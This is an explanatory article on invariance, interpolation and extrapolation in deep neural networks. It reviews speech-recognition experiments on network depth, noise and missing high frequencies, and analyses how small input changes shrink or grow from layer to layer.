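# Invariance and extrapolation failure in deep networks

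## What do invariance, interpolation and extrapolation mean for a neural network?

A deep neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input into an answer, such as a sound recording into a word or a photograph into the name of an object. As the input passes through the network, the intermediate results depend less and less on details irrelevant to the answer, such as who is speaking, how noisy the room is or where the light comes from. Researchers call this property invariance. It holds fairly well for inputs that resemble the training examples, but often fails for inputs that differ from them in a way not covered in training. Researchers call that a failure to extrapolate. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013) reported both findings for speech recognition in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

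### Layers, units and representations

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit performs one small calculation. It multiplies every number yᵢ that arrives from the layer below by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products, and adds a constant bⱼ, the bias:

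xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ

The unit then sends this total through a fixed curve and passes the result upwards. Networks of about 2012 typically used the sigmoid (or logistic) curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Many later networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. When a large total grows further, say from 5 to 6, the output of a sigmoid unit barely changes, from about 0.993 to 0.998, while the output of a ReLU rises from 5 to 6.

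A layer's representation of an input is the vector of its units' outputs for that input. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A simple classifier, the softmax layer, sits on top of them. It computes a total xⱼ for each class j and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to one: pⱼ = e^(xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(xₖ).

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives these formulas and describes how such networks learn. For a training example whose class is known, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight. Training then repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, over many examples, without anyone specifying in advance what a hidden unit should respond to.

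Yu and colleagues describe the trained network as hidden layers that transform the input into a final representation, followed by a softmax layer that classifies it. The softmax layer can only draw flat boundaries between classes (straight lines, if the representation had two dimensions), so any more complex separation has to happen in the hidden layers. Engineers used to design the features for such classifiers by hand, but a deep network learns the features and the classifier together.

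### Invariance and discrimination

Every input mixes content with variability. Content is what the answer depends on, such as the word spoken or the object shown. Variability is everything else that differs between inputs, such as the speaker, microphone, background noise, rotation or lighting. Which is which depends on the task. For a program that identifies speakers, the voice is content and the words are variability.

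Write g for a transformation that changes only variability, such as a rotation of an image, and gx for the transformed input. A function f, which may be one layer's representation or the whole network's output, is invariant to g if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x. On its own this is easy to achieve, and worthless. A function that outputs the number 7 whatever the input satisfies the equation perfectly and carries no information. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore add a second requirement, which they call selectivity: two inputs may share a representation only if one is a transformed version of the other. Other researchers speak of discriminative representations and usually mean something looser, namely that inputs from different classes stay apart.

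A toy task that illustrates both requirements is to recognise a pattern on a ring of four pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), wherever the pattern sits on the ring. Here the content is the pattern, and the variability is its position.

- The raw list of pixels separates all patterns, but it is not invariant: 1100 and 0110 show the same pattern and get different lists.
- The number of bright pixels is invariant, but it gives 2 for both 1100 and 1010, which are different patterns.
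- The number of bright pixels together with the number of bright neighbouring pairs gives (2, 1) for 1100 in every position and (2, 0) for 1010 in every position.

The sixteen possible rings contain only six patterns, and the last representation gives each pattern its own pair of numbers, so it discards only the position.

The example also shows how a designer can guarantee invariance. Suppose the designer multiplies each pixel by its right-hand neighbour. When the pattern shifts, the four products shift with it, but their sum stays the same. The products are equivariant, meaning that they change in a predictable way, and the sum is invariant. Anselmi and colleagues prove more generally that averaging any measurement over all the transformed copies of an input gives an invariant measurement. They point out that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, compute averages of this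 kind by applying the same weights at many positions and pooling the results. This built-in invariance holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. An ordinary network has no such guarantee and must learn invariance from varied training examples. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) found that this learned invariance depends strongly on the inputs that the network trained on.

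Invariance is useful mainly because it reduces the amount of training data needed. Anselmi and colleagues consider images of p × p pixels in which an object fills a k × k window on a blank background. A linear classifier that has to handle every object position needs a number of training examples proportional to p². If each object were first moved to the centre, the number would be proportional to k². For an object 10 pixels wide in an image 100 pixels wide, that is a hundredth as many examples.

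Too much invariance, however, removes distinctions that a network needs. When Moskalev and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in any of four orientations, they left out the digit 9, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and full rotation invariance would have merged the two classes. A measure of invariance, similarly, should not give a high score to a unit that responds to everything. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, score a hidden unit by dividing how often it responds to transformed versions of its preferred inputs by how often it responds to random inputs. A unit that always responds scores 1, while one that responds to every transformed version of its preferred inputs but only 1% of random inputs scores 100.

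Much of the variability in real data is less tidy than a shift on a ring. Street noise in a recording, for example, has no fixed number of positions and cannot be removed exactly. For small disturbances of this kind, Anselmi and colleagues consider stability a more natural requirement than strict equality. A representation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Experimenters therefore measure how far f(gx) is from f(x) and treat invariance as a matter of degree.

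The other complication is that content and variability are often correlated in the data. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses the example of apples, whose colour is related to their ripeness. It defines invariance with the content held fixed, so a representation of ripeness can be invariant to colour even though it differs, on average, between red and green apples. A proper test compares inputs with the same content that differ only in the variability under study, such as one sentence recorded through two microphones.

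### Interpolation, extrapolation and mismatch

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" come from the study of processes in time. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), Kolmogorov and Wiener used "extrapolation" in the 1940s for predicting the future of a process from its past, and "interpolation" for estimating its value between two observations. Machine learning researchers later applied both terms to inputs of any kind. As a working definition, interpolation is prediction on inputs that resemble the training data, and extrapolation is prediction on inputs outside the training data's range of variation.

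Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, similarly limit interpolation to regions where training examples are sufficiently dense. They attribute neural networks' poor performance elsewhere to the networks' flexibility. A flexible model makes almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, which helps where examples are plentiful but leaves the model's behaviour arbitrary where there are none.

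Researchers disagree on the precise definitions. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) counts a test input as extrapolation if any of its features falls outside the range seen in training. Balestriero and colleagues instead use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that closeness to training examples is more relevant to accuracy. Many papers also use "interpolation regime" in a different sense, to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error, wherever the test inputs lie.

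Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating depends partly on how its input is described. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compute sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. Its error, as a percentage of the target's average size, was 0.3% on that interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. When they gave a network of the same design the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, the error was 0.3% on both intervals. The pair traces the same circle on both, so extrapolation in x became interpolation in the new coordinates. The second task is artificially easy because one of its inputs, sin x, is the answer, but the geometric point still holds. It applies to deep networks because each hidden layer also changes the coordinates. An image whose pixel values are far from the training data might be close to that data a few layers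 later, though only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

Mismatch means a systematic difference between training inputs and test inputs, for example training in a quiet studio and testing in a car. Statisticians call such test inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Mismatch often leads to extrapolation, but either can occur without the other. Suppose that a tenth of the training recordings and half of the test recordings come from women. The distributions differ, yet every test voice may resemble some training voice. Conversely, Engelke and colleagues study extrapolation without a change of distribution, where a rare event, such as record-breaking weather, exceeds everything in the training sample because the sample was finite.

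### How a speech recogniser of about 2012 worked

The two findings first appeared side by side in speech recognition. A recogniser cut the recording into short overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long. For each frame, it computed the energy in a filter bank, a set of a few dozen frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. It then scored the frame against several thousand classes called senones, which are pieces of a speech sound in the context of its neighbours. For decades, recognisers did this with Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), which describe the typical frames of each class as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. GMMs work best when the input numbers are nearly independent of one another, so engineers usually compressed the band energies further first. Deep networks could use the band energies directly. They took those of a frame and its neighbours,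 often eleven frames at once, and computed a probability for every senone. In both designs, a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which sound is likely to follow which, combined the results across frames, and a language model gave higher scores to plausible sequences of words.

The standard measure of success is the word error rate (WER). *Deep Representation Learning in Speech Processing* (Latif, Rana and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "call my brother now" and the recogniser returns "call brother no", it has deleted one word and substituted another, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%. Hinton and colleagues report that replacing the GMMs with a network of seven hidden layers cut the rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on recorded telephone conversations from the Switchboard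 collection. Latif and colleagues recount that other network designs soon overtook this one.

These networks coped well with unfamiliar speakers. Adjusting the features to each speaker in advance brought little further improvement, so Hinton and colleagues thought the hidden layers were probably already removing speaker differences step by step. Networks can still fail on other changes that people handle easily. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on handwritten digits that does poorly on printed ones, which most people find easier to read. In the 2013 speech study, Yu and colleagues removed all frequencies above 4 kHz, about what an old telephone line removes, and people follow telephone calls without trouble. A network trained only on full-frequency recordings had a word error rate of 27.5% on such recordings and 53.5%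 on the same recordings without the high frequencies. When those frequencies were also removed from part of the training data, the second figure fell to 29.3%.

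## What did the speech recognition experiments find?

Yu and four colleagues at Microsoft used telephone conversations to measure the effect of network depth, newspaper sentences read aloud to measure the effect of noise, and spoken web searches to measure the effect of missing high frequencies. For the web searches, they also measured how much each layer's representation changed when the high frequencies were missing.

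### Depth

For the depth experiment, the researchers trained networks on 309 hours of Switchboard recordings and varied the number of hidden layers. Deeper networks also have more weights, which alone might explain an improvement. To check this, the researchers trained networks with a single, wider hidden layer and the same number of weights as some of the deep ones.

| Hidden layers of 2,048 units | WER | Single layer with as many weights | WER |
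|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | | |
| 2 | 20.4% | | |
| 3 | 18.4% | | |
| 4 | 17.8% | | |
| 5 | 17.2% | 3,772 units | 22.5% |
| 7 | 17.1% | 4,634 units | 22.6% |
| 9 | 17.0% | | |

The GMM recogniser used for comparison had an error rate of 23.6%. A network with one hidden layer did slightly worse, while one with nine layers made 28% fewer errors than the GMM recogniser. Widening the network helped less than adding layers, since even a single layer of about 16,000 units reached only 22.1%. Most of the gain from depth came from the first few layers. Adding a second layer lowered the error rate by 3.8 percentage points, and going from five layers to nine lowered it by 0.2.

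Seltzer (2014), one of the five researchers, reported in *Robustness is dead! Long live robustness!* that the gain from adding layers levelled off sooner on a smaller task. With about 10 hours of training speech from Aurora 4, the collection of newspaper sentences, networks of three, five, seven and nine layers had error rates of 14.2%, 13.8%, 13.7% and 13.9%.

Yu and colleagues argued that deeper networks both remove more variability and separate the speech sounds better. Either effect could lower error rates, so the noise and bandwidth experiments are a more direct test of the claim about variability.

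### Noise

Aurora 4 contains sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Its set for multi-condition training, which means training on a deliberate mixture of recording conditions, has 7,137 recordings from 83 speakers. Half of the recordings come from a high-quality microphone close to the mouth and half from one of 18 other microphones. Some are clean, and the rest contain one of six noises: street traffic, a train station, a car, a restaurant, an airport or the babble of many voices.

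The signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB), compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise. The speech has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB, ten times at 10 dB and about three times at 5 dB. The noisy training recordings had ratios between 10 and 20 dB.

Yu and colleagues compared a network with seven hidden layers with published results from GMM recognisers trained on the same recordings. The strongest GMM recogniser adapted to the noise, the microphone and the speaker.

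| Recogniser | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Noise and other microphone | Average of 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GMM | 14.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 23.6% |
| Adapted GMM | 5.6% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| Deep network | 5.6% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 20.0% | 13.4% |

The deep network matched the best published average error rate with ordinary training and a single pass over each test recording, whereas the adapted GMM systems needed several passes. When trained only on clean speech, the network had an average error rate of 30.6%, worse than the plain GMM with multi-condition training. The network's robustness to noise therefore came from the noisy training examples, not from depth alone.

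The 13.4% result mostly measures interpolation. The test recordings contained the same six types of noise as the training recordings, at 5 to 15 dB. About half of that range overlaps with the training range, and in the other half the noise is louder than in training. A harder test would use noises absent from training. Seltzer reported that on Aurora 4, even after multi-condition training, the error rate in unfamiliar environments was about twice the rate for familiar noises.

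Serdyuk, Audhkhasi and colleagues (2016), in *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition*, varied the number of noise types in the training data. They started with clean speech and airport noise, added the other types one at a time, and always tested on all six. The average error rate of an ordinary network with six hidden layers went down as follows:

| Noise types in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
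|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 18.1% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.6% |

Each new type also added 446 noisy recordings, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of noisy speech rather than its variety. When airport noise was the only type in training, the network's error rate was 18.1%, far below the 30.6% that Yu and colleagues obtained by training on clean speech alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and training sets, but it suggests that training on one type of noise partly helps with others.

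Serdyuk and colleagues also tried to enforce invariance directly. They attached a small classifier to the fourth hidden layer, trained it to tell clean speech from noisy speech, and trained the layers below to make it fail. With one noise type in training, this lowered the average error rate from 18.1% to 16.4%, but with all six types the rate was 12.6% with or without it.

Better noise removal may also not be the main reason why deep networks beat GMMs. If it were, their lead should be largest in the worst conditions. *A comparative analytic study* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods across noise levels, recording devices and speaking rates, and found that the deep network was better throughout by a nearly uniform margin. The network also made 15.6% to 39.8% fewer errors on every speech sound. On Aurora 4, the lead shrank in worse conditions. The deep network made 61%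 fewer errors than the plain GMM on clean speech but only 36% fewer on noisy speech from another microphone. A network that is better at telling speech sounds apart in all conditions would produce this pattern too.

Large differences between conditions also remained. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the deep network's performance fell by 1% to 2% for every decibel drop in signal-to-noise ratio. When people spoke 30% faster or slower than the rate the network handled best, its word error rate rose by a relative 15% to 30%.

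### Missing high frequencies

The bandwidth experiment is easier to interpret because it changed only one property of the speech. A digital recording stores a fixed number of measurements per second, which limits the frequencies it can capture. Wideband recordings store 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz) and capture frequencies up to 8 kHz, while narrowband recordings store 8,000 (8 kHz), the rate of traditional telephone lines, and capture frequencies only up to 4 kHz.

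Li, Yu and colleagues (2012) described the recogniser in *Improving wideband speech recognition using mixed-bandwidth training data in CD-DNN-HMM*. They wanted to use narrowband recordings as additional training data for a wideband recogniser. To feed both into one network, they treated narrowband speech as wideband speech with some values missing.

Yu and colleagues used a bank of 29 filters. The lowest 22 covered 0 to 4 kHz and the top 7 covered 4 to 8 kHz. For each filter in each of eleven frames, the network received the log energy and two numbers describing how that energy was changing, which made 29 × 3 × 11 = 957 inputs. They produced narrowband speech by downsampling wideband recordings, and set the top 7 filters to 0. The lower 22 filters kept their values, so a wideband recording and its narrowband copy differed in 7 × 3 × 11 = 231 inputs, about a quarter of them.

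The training data consisted of 72 hours of spoken web searches from one period and 197 hours from another. The researchers trained one network on all 269 hours as wideband speech, and another on the same recordings with the 197 hours converted to narrowband. The test set contained 9,562 searches, each in wideband and narrowband versions.

| Training data | Wideband test | Narrowband test |
|---|---|---|
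| 269 hours wideband | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| 72 hours wideband, 197 hours narrowband | 28.3% | 29.3% |

The wideband network lost 26 points on narrowband speech. Changing the training data removed 24.2 of them, so most of the loss came from the network's lack of training on such input. Little of it came from the information missing in narrowband speech. The mixed network scored only one point worse on narrowband speech than on wideband speech, so the frequencies below 4 kHz contain nearly everything a recogniser needs for this task.

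The mixed network's error rate on wideband speech was only 0.8 points higher than the other network's, even though it was trained on just 72 hours of wideband speech, about a quarter as much.

How the experimenters represented the missing frequencies also matters. They set the energies in the top seven filters to exactly 0 throughout the recording, which does not happen in wideband speech, where those energies keep changing. The narrowband copy sounds only slightly dull to a listener, but the wideband network's training data contained no input of this kind.

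### Later experiments on bandwidth

Later experiments with larger collections of speech found a smaller effect and raised doubts about its cause. *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Mac, Cui and colleagues, 2019) used 1,150 hours of wideband speech, such as news broadcasts and dictation, and 2,300 hours of real telephone speech. A network trained on the wideband speech had an average error rate of 25.0% on four telephone test sets, compared with 17.8% for a network trained on telephone speech. Training on both kinds gave 17.4% to 17.8%, depending on the size of the network. This agrees with the 2013 result, though the failure is much milder.

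Mac and colleagues then downsampled the wideband training data to match the bandwidth of the test speech. The average error rate on telephone speech was still 25.0%, so bandwidth apparently contributed little to the failure in this experiment. The remaining explanation, which they mention as a possibility, is that news and dictation differ from telephone conversations in other ways.

One possible reason bandwidth mattered so much more in 2013 is how the studies treated the missing frequencies. Mac and colleagues converted the telephone recordings to the 16 kHz format, passed them through the complete wideband filter bank and subtracted each filter's average over the recording, without setting any filters to 0. Subtracting the average removes any constant offset, so the empty filters may have given the network less unusual inputs. The two studies also differed in network design and data, and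 neither isolates this cause.

In *Bandwidth Embeddings for Mixed-bandwidth Speech Recognition*, Mantena, Kalinli and colleagues (2019) found that adding narrowband examples can even increase errors on narrowband speech. They had 3,400 hours of wideband speech and 600 hours of narrowband speech. A network trained only on the wideband part had an error rate of 23.8% on narrowband speech, compared with 26.2% after training on both parts. This happened because the researchers had computed the filters separately for each recording format, so the same network input represented different frequencies in wideband and narrowband speech. When they converted all recordings to the 16 kHz format, which aligned the frequencies, mixed training gave an error rate of 20.9%.

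Telling the network which kind of speech it was receiving helped further. Mantena and colleagues gave it a learned vector for each bandwidth, which shifted the biases of one of its layers. This reduced the error rate on narrowband speech to 18.2% with aligned filters, and from 26.2% to 20.2% without them. You and Xu (2014), in *Improving wideband acoustic models using mixed-bandwidth training data via DNN adaptation*, had already argued that networks can share their hidden layers and classifier between bandwidths but need a separate input transformation for each. Yu and colleagues summed up their experiment as "learning by seeing". The later results add the condition that the network must receive the examples in a form that lets it relate one kind of speech to the other.

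Much larger recognisers still make many errors on telephone speech. *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 28.7% on recorded customer calls in English for Whisper-large-v3, a widely used general-purpose recogniser with 1.5 billion parameters. Further training on customer calls cut the error rate of NeMo, a much smaller model, from 29.5% to 15.2%. That training also covered the vocabulary and speaking style of such calls, so adapting to telephone bandwidth accounts for an unknown share of the improvement.

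*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing programs that locate the boundaries between words. Reducing the same recordings to 8 kHz, which removes the high frequencies, increased the average error of one program, Qwen3-ForcedAligner, from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds. The error of another program, based on a speech model called MMS, barely changed, rising from 37.5 to 37.9 milliseconds.

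Developers still use the 2012 remedy. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes converting wideband recordings to telephone quality while training a recogniser for Saudi and Gulf Arabic. The same procedure produces the telephone test sets, so those tests, like the one in 2013, measure performance on the same distortion that the training data contained.

Real telephone lines can differ from simulated ones. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) examines programs that separate a caller's voice from background noise. Half of their training calls had no energy in the upper frequencies, but the line the developers had to serve had flat background noise there. In a reconstruction of that line with six callers, every program lost a large share of the words when the caller was in a noisy place. Even with the high-frequency noise filtered out beforehand, recognition was worse than with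 no separation program, so the unfamiliar noise can explain only part of the loss.

### Distances between paired inputs

Yu and colleagues examined the two networks from the 2013 experiment using 40,000 frames from the test set, each in a wideband and a narrowband version. At each hidden layer, they computed the Euclidean distance between a frame's two representations across all 2,048 units.

At the output, they measured how much the two sets of senone probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the list of probabilities for the wideband frame and q the list for the narrowband frame, it is

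KL = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is measured in nats and equals 0 when the lists are identical. The last column of the table shows the mixed network's value divided by the wideband network's value.

| Layer | Wideband network | Mixed network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.28 | 7.32 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 10.38 | 5.39 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8.04 | 4.49 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 8.53 | 4.74 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.01 | 5.39 | 0.60 |
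| 6 | 8.46 | 4.75 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 5.27 | 3.12 | 0.59 |
| Output (KL) | 2.03 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

From layer 1 to layer 7, the distance falls to 40% of its initial value in the wideband network, which fails on narrowband speech, and to 43% in the mixed network, which copes with it. Yu and colleagues concluded that the layers progressively suppress the difference between the two kinds of speech. But because the distance shrinks by almost the same proportion in both networks, a reduction of this size evidently doesn't guarantee that a network can handle the change.

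The networks already differ at layer 1, where the mixed network's distance is 45% smaller. The deeper layers mostly preserve this advantage, with the ratio of its distance to the other network's staying between 0.52 and 0.60. Since the paired inputs differ essentially only in the 231 values from the top filters, the mixed network's first layer must be less sensitive to those values, either because its weights on them are smaller or because its units operate where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

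The two networks differ most at the output. In the wideband network, the KL divergence was 2.03 nats, which means that removing the high frequencies typically lowered the probability of a plausible senone by a factor of e^2.03, or about 7.6. In the mixed network, the divergence was 0.22 nats, a factor of about 1.2. The difference was smaller at layer 7, immediately below the output, where the mixed network's distance was 59% of the wideband network's. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. By that rule of thumb, the smaller distance at layer 7 would reduce the divergence from 2.03 to about 0.7, which is still well above the measured 0.22.

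The direction of the change could explain the rest. The weighted sums in the softmax layer respond strongly to changes in some directions and not at all to changes in others. For example, if a representation has two units and a class total depends only on the first, even a large change in the second has no effect on the total. The mixed network may have moved the difference between wideband and narrowband speech into directions that don't affect its class totals.

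Recent measurements also show that a sound can move a network's representation further yet harm its performance less. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) added everyday sounds to recordings and tested eight speech networks with fixed weights. When the sounds ran through the whole recording, those that moved the representation further also tended to harm performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. This relation broke down when they placed the same sound either in the pauses or over the speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, continuous or nearly continuous sounds moved the representation further when placed in the pauses, but raised the word error rate by only 0.5 points, compared with 5.6 points when placed over the speech. Kovalev and Manocha suggest that the direction in which the representation moves may explain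 the difference, but they leave testing this to future work.

The 2013 distances also lack a baseline. A network could halve every distance by halving every unit's output, without becoming more invariant. Showing that the deeper layers suppress bandwidth in particular would require measuring the distance between frames of different speech sounds at each layer. If that distance also fell to 40%, the layers would have shrunk the differences between speech sounds as much as the differences in bandwidth. Methods that train a network to reduce such distances, as *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) proposes for clean and noisy recordings, need the same check. Kovalev and Manocha provide a baseline of this kind by dividing each distance by the distance between two recordings of the same actor speaking the same sentence in the same way.

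The distance does not fall at every layer, either. Between layers 3 and 5 it rises by 12% in the wideband network and by 20% in the mixed one, and the largest single drop in both networks then comes at the last hidden layer. Yu and colleagues had calculated that each layer of a similar network, trained on Switchboard, shrinks small changes in its input on average. Their calculation does not cover setting a quarter of the inputs to 0, because that is a large change.

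## Why do small input changes shrink from layer to layer, and do they always?

Yu and colleagues explained invariance by calculating how a single sigmoid layer affects a small change in its input. If every layer shrinks the change it receives, little of the noise in the input reaches the classifier. The calculation fits the sigmoid network they measured, but it depends on conditions that other networks and inputs don't always meet.

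### The gain of a single layer

If a unit's inputs change by small amounts dᵢ, its weighted total changes by Σᵢ wᵢⱼdᵢ. The unit's output hⱼ then changes by this amount multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid curve, which is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ). For the whole layer at once, the rule is

change in h ≈ diag(h(1 − h)) Wᵀ d

Here d is the list of input changes, W is the table of weights, and diag(h(1 − h)) multiplies each unit's result by that unit's slope.

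The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at an output of 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99. Units with outputs this close to 0 or 1 are called saturated.

The layer gain is the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change. It depends on the direction of d, because some combinations of input changes add up in the weighted sums and others cancel out. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector, so the norm of diag(h(1 − h)) Wᵀ is an upper limit on the layer gain. If this limit were 0.8 in each of six layers, a small change would keep at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of its original length.

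Yu and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers of 2,048 units on 30 hours of Switchboard conversations, then computed the norm for each layer on six hours of other Switchboard speech. The average norm was below 1 in every layer, while the maximum was above 1. They concluded that small disturbances shrink at each higher layer.

The norm measures growth in the direction in which a change grows most, so a typical change shrinks more than one in that direction. But an average over many frames can hide frames in which changes grow. Suppose that every layer had a norm of 0.2 for half of the frames and 1.5 for the other half, which gives an average of 0.85 in each layer. If the same frames had the high norm in all six layers, a change in those frames could grow by a factor of up to 1.5⁶, or about 11. Averages and maxima for separate layers cannot rule this out.

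### Why some changes have to grow

A classifier also has to separate inputs that are nearly identical but belong to different classes. If every layer shrank every change, two such inputs would be even closer together in the top hidden layer. Yu and colleagues therefore considered norms above 1 necessary near the class boundaries. Very large weights in the softmax layer could enlarge the difference again, but the hidden layers evidently enlarge some differences too, since their maximum norms exceed 1.

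Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, explain why invariance can make a network more sensitive near a boundary between classes. In a simplified version of their example, the class of a point on a plane depends only on its horizontal position. Two training points of different classes lie close together horizontally but far apart vertically. A network that responds to both coordinates can separate them with a gradual change in output, because they are far apart. A network that ignores the vertical coordinate must change its output steeply to separate them across the narrow horizontal gap. The same steep change runs along the entire boundary, including places without training points, which improves the network's accuracy on new inputs.

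A good classifier in this example has a gain near 0 for vertical changes and a high gain for horizontal ones. A layer's norm cannot show this difference because it is a single number for all directions.

### Small weights or saturated units

Yu and colleagues said the average norms were low because many units were saturated and most weights in a wide layer are small. In their network, 98% of the weights outside the input layer were below 0.5 in magnitude.

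A rough calculation suggests that small weights alone don't guarantee that changes shrink. A large square matrix of random numbers has a norm of about 2s√n, where s is the numbers' standard deviation and n is the number of rows. With 2,048 rows and a standard deviation of 0.05, practically every weight is below 0.5, but the norm is still about 4.5. Multiplying by the largest possible slope, 0.25, gives 1.1. If the weights followed a bell curve with exactly 98% of them below 0.5, their standard deviation would be about 0.21 and the product about 4.9. To bring that below 1, the units would need slopes of about 0.05, and so outputs near 0.05 or 0.95. Trained weights aren't random, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show that a layer can meet the 98% condition and still enlarge some changes unless many of its units are saturated.

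The condition is easier to meet for a change in a random direction. The same random matrix, with standard deviation s = 0.05, lengthens such a change by a factor of about s√n, or 2.3, and a slope of 0.25 reduces this factor to 0.57. Most small changes would therefore shrink even without saturation, though changes in a few directions could still grow.

Saturation also doesn't protect against large changes. A unit with a total of 5 has an output of 0.993 and a slope of 0.0066. At that slope, a disturbance that lowers the total by 5 would lower the output by 0.03. The output actually falls by 0.49, to 0.5, which is about fifteen times as much. Yu and colleagues accordingly limited their conclusion to small disturbances around the training samples.

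### Worst-case changes

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Many methods for finding these alterations look for the directions in which the output is most sensitive. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, distinguish this worst-case sensitivity from the average sensitivity they measured.

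Random and deliberately chosen changes of the same size can have very different effects when an input consists of many numbers. As an extreme case, suppose the output of the speech network with 957 inputs responds to changes in only one direction. A random change has on average about 1/√957, or 1/31, of its length in that direction, so a change of the same length aimed in that direction would have about 31 times the effect. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, the factor would be almost 400. A network can therefore be insensitive to ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the change deliberately.

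Adversarial examples don't contradict the 2013 measurement. Yu and colleagues found norms above 1 for some frames, and their norms leave out the softmax layer, which can enlarge a change again. A change too small for people to notice can also still be large by the measure used in the calculation, because many tiny changes add up. Changing each of 957 input values by 0.1 moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 3.1. Adversarial examples do refute the broader idea that a trained network suppresses every imperceptible change.

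Whether a unit responds to a change depends more on the kind of change than on its size. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in 77 output units of ResNet50, an image network. Each unit stands for a category such as "cup", and the searches began with an image that strongly excites it. One search looked for images whose pixels differed as much as possible from the starting image but which produced the same response. These lowered the response by 34% on average. The other looked for images that differed as little as possible but suppressed the response, and these lowered it by 111%, to below zero. The network had already been trained against adversarial examples, and suppressing its units took large, visible changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible ones.

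### Networks without sigmoid units

Many later networks use ReLU units, to which the 2013 argument does not apply directly. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its total is positive and 0 otherwise, so an active unit passes on the full change in its total. In the random example above, a typical change shrank to 57% of its length in an unsaturated sigmoid layer, but it would grow to 160% in a ReLU layer with the same weights and half of its units active. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) proves that a ReLU never increases the variance of the numbers it receives, so any growth must come from the weights.

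To compare networks of different designs, researchers can measure the sensitivity of the whole network with the input-output Jacobian. This is a table that records, for every output pᵢ and every input xⱼ, how fast the output changes with the input:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ

It is the product of the corresponding tables for all the layers, including the softmax layer. Novak and colleagues summarise it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding random noise with a small variance s² to each input changes the outputs by a mean squared distance of about s² times the square of this norm.

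Novak and colleagues studied a network that correctly classified every training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured the norm of the network's Jacobian along three closed curves through the space of possible images. One curve passed through random images, another through three training images of different digits, and the last through three training images of the same digit. The norm was much lower near the training images than away from them. ReLU units also switched on or off less often near the training images. Each switch changes how the network responds to further input changes.

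Part of the drop in the Jacobian may reflect the network's confidence. With two classes, the softmax multiplies every sensitivity by p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. Training pushes p close to 1 for the training images, which makes this factor small for them. But the number of switches does not depend on the softmax, so confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

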